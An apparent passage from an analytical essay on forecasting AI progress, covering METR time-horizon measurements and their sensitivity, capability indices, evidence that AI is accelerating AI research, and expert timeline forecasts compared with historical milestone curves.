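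| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by roughly 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% possible |

The second result is odd because better performance on easy tasks lowers the horizon. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50 percent up to longer task lengths.

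The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if all the times are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. At the recent rate, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time would be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

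An hour of human time may not represent the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2023 and 2024 could therefore come from measuring difficulty in human time. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth from 110 minutes to 12 hours, which lies outside it, but there is little evidence about how human time relates to difficulty for tasks that take weeks.

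Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks. A forecast based on the software series doesn't automatically apply to office work, let alone laboratory experiments.

### Capability indices

Individual AI tests, or benchmarks, soon stop being useful because the best models get nearly everything right. An index solves this by joining old and new tests into a single spliced series. Ho and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory, on which Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its basic form, the model is

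score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. This resembles METR's equation, with difficulty estimated from AI scores instead of human working time. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, two models don't need to have taken the same tests, provided that other models' results connect those tests.

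The index has no natural zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if every C and D increases by 10, or if every C and D doubles while α halves. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a range of about 152 to 158, but this doesn't make it 10 percent more capable than a model that scored 140.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Suppose the best model scores 100, 110, 120 and 140 in successive years. The gain in points doubles in the last year, but the rate of progress stays the same if points above 120 are half as hard to gain. The same problem affects claims that progress has stalled. Lewis is right that we can't read the rate of progress in "capability" off an index. An index can still be useful for forecasting if its score reliably predicts something people care about, such as the share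 of a company's research that AI can do.

### Whether progress is exponential, accelerating or slowing

The evidence for steady exponential growth is that it has described METR's series well for years. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it sees no slowdown and early data provide almost no information about a ceiling.

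Those comparisons are now old, and forecasts based on the long-run rate have been too cautious. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that horizons would double every 170 days and calculated that models would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in four years. That rate implies an 80 percent horizon of about 26 minutes in August 2025 and about 3 hours in December 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for a somewhat faster trend and expected a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too low.

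The data support at least one structural break. Epoch AI finds that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90 percent in April 2024, and that METR's series sped up by 40 percent that October. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. But one increase in the growth rate doesn't mean that the rate will keep rising, as it would on a hyperbola. The two patterns are hard to tell apart, as they are in the older computing series.

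The best argument for continued acceleration is that AI now helps to improve AI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

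Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Let g be the yearly logarithmic growth rate of training compute and a that of algorithmic gains, so that effective compute grows at g + a. If g stays the same and the total doubles, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

s = (2(g + a) − g)/a = 2 + g/a

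With compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic gains sixfold, s is about 2.8, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling progress with the same computing would then take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, she suggests that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while staff informally estimated about twelve times.

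If this effect compounds, progress will keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The evidence for the doubling is unusually direct, because METR had access to the company's internal data. But outsiders can't check most of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

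In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but doesn't think this makes runaway growth inevitable. Experiments need computing power, and a shortage could slow progress later even if it hasn't yet. Some algorithms may also work only at larger training scales. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^r, a faster rate could simply mean that k has risen. Continued acceleration requires r above 1, and one year of faster progress doesn't establish that.

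Others expect a slowdown because some causes of recent growth can't last. Developers gained a lot by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, but they can't keep increasing its share of the total once that share is large. Redwood Research also expected the growth in computing to slow towards the end of its four-year forecast. This argument is hard to test against the existing series because the slowdown may not have started yet.

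The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks a gap between benchmarks and real work is visible now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used ECI scores to estimate METR horizons for recent models and compared the estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated 80 percent horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures put OpenAI's internal horizon at roughly 12 minutes, and he found that it grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

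This is strong evidence that METR's tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work that takes people the same time, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Other tests support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

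Naam's evidence that growth is slowing is weaker. It covers only four months, and an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15 percent of real tasks are impossible because of missing information, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of the other two companies.

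The OpenAI data also look different at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If success falls with task length at the same rate as it does for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the 50 percent horizon grew nearly sixfold in seven months, doubling about every three months. This calculation is rough, and employees may have changed which tasks they gave to AI. But it suggests that AI's performance on real work can lag far behind its performance on benchmarks and still improve about as quickly.

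### From a time horizon to a date for automated research

The table extends METR's series from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, where a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. In the last row, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Assumed doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
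| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4 months, shrinking by 10% each time | March 2027 | November 2027 |

With a constant four-month doubling time, starting from the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 would make the dates about five months later, and starting from the high end would make them about ten months earlier. In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. That date would be October 2032 if each doubling took 5 percent less time than the one before, and October 2027 if each took 20 percent less. No measurement in the series is precise enough to distinguish between these figures.

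To get a date for automating research from these, a forecaster also has to judge how long a horizon research work requires. Redwood Research suggested that AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at an 80 percent horizon of one month, but gave this as an opinion. Choosing a working year instead adds 14 months to the date in the second row of the table and 25 months to the date in the first.

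The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds this judgement into a formal model. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The project originally chose the time horizon it thought such an AI would have, then estimated how much effective compute a model would need to reach that horizon. Simulations can show how uncertainty about growth affects the forecast date, but the date still depends on the chosen horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

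AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved founder Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in November 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Before this, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The main new evidence was METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic, so these dates depend heavily on one year at that company.

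A larger panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance of this before 2100 at 80 percent and, assuming it happens, expected it in 2050. The experts' middle 50 percent range was 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047.

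The panel also forecast METR's series, with much earlier dates. The median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from the different milestones and from judgements about how much work remains once AI can complete day-long software tasks. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and underestimated the near-term trend. Its median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but Mythos Preview reached that range before the survey closed. This is a reason to move the panel's forecasts for software tasks somewhat earlier, but not necessarily its dates for accountants, lawyers and teachers.

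### AI as the next revolution in a historical sequence

A different argument places AI in a sequence after agriculture, printing and the steam engine. The forecasting panel made a similar comparison using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, a 24 percent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's, and an 11 percent chance that it would be higher still. They used the comparison to express how large an effect they expect, not to calculate the date.

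Korotayev's milestone curves give dates of 2027 from Panov's list and 2029 from Modis's. These match the AI Futures Project's forecast and Kurzweil's long-standing prediction of human-level AI by 2029. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this. If AI transforms society by 2029, some people will probably say that the milestone curves predicted it.

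If AI succeeds in 2028, the match with the predicted dates would be weak evidence for the curves, partly because there are so many such dates. Adams's method gives 2025 on one assumption, the population hyperbola gave November 2026, Schmidhuber's list ends in 2040, and Roodman's median is 2047. Any year from 2022 to 2050 is within six years of one of these dates or one of Korotayev's two. Other calculations gave 1921, 1981 and 2004, which people would be less likely to mention.

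AI's arrival would also be weaker evidence for the milestone curve to anyone who already expected it by then, for instance because of the measured series. Suppose transformative AI would have an 80 percent chance of arriving between 2027 and 2029 if the curve described a real pattern. If it did arrive then, someone who would have given it a 5 percent chance without the pattern should multiply their odds that the pattern is real by 16. Someone who would have given it 50 percent anyway, because of progress in AI research, should multiply them by only 1.6.

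Korotayev's curve forecasts a series of milestones at shrinking intervals. If the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone, literally extending the curve toward its 2029 singularity puts the next ones in late 2025, mid-2027, early 2028 and mid-2028. A single transformation in 2028 wouldn't match that sequence. Korotayev expects change to slow after the singularity date, and Modis expects the next milestone around 2050, so AI progress that kept accelerating through the 2030s would contradict both forecasts.

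A better argument for a real connection is that the same process might drive both. AI systems that do research could restore the loop between population and ideas in Kremer's model, which weakened as families became smaller. A company can turn income into more AI systems much faster than a society can raise and educate more scientists. If restoring the loop accelerated growth across the whole economy, that would support Kremer's and Roodman's explanation of growth. It would support the milestone dates much less, because the explanation doesn't depend on which events someone put on a list.
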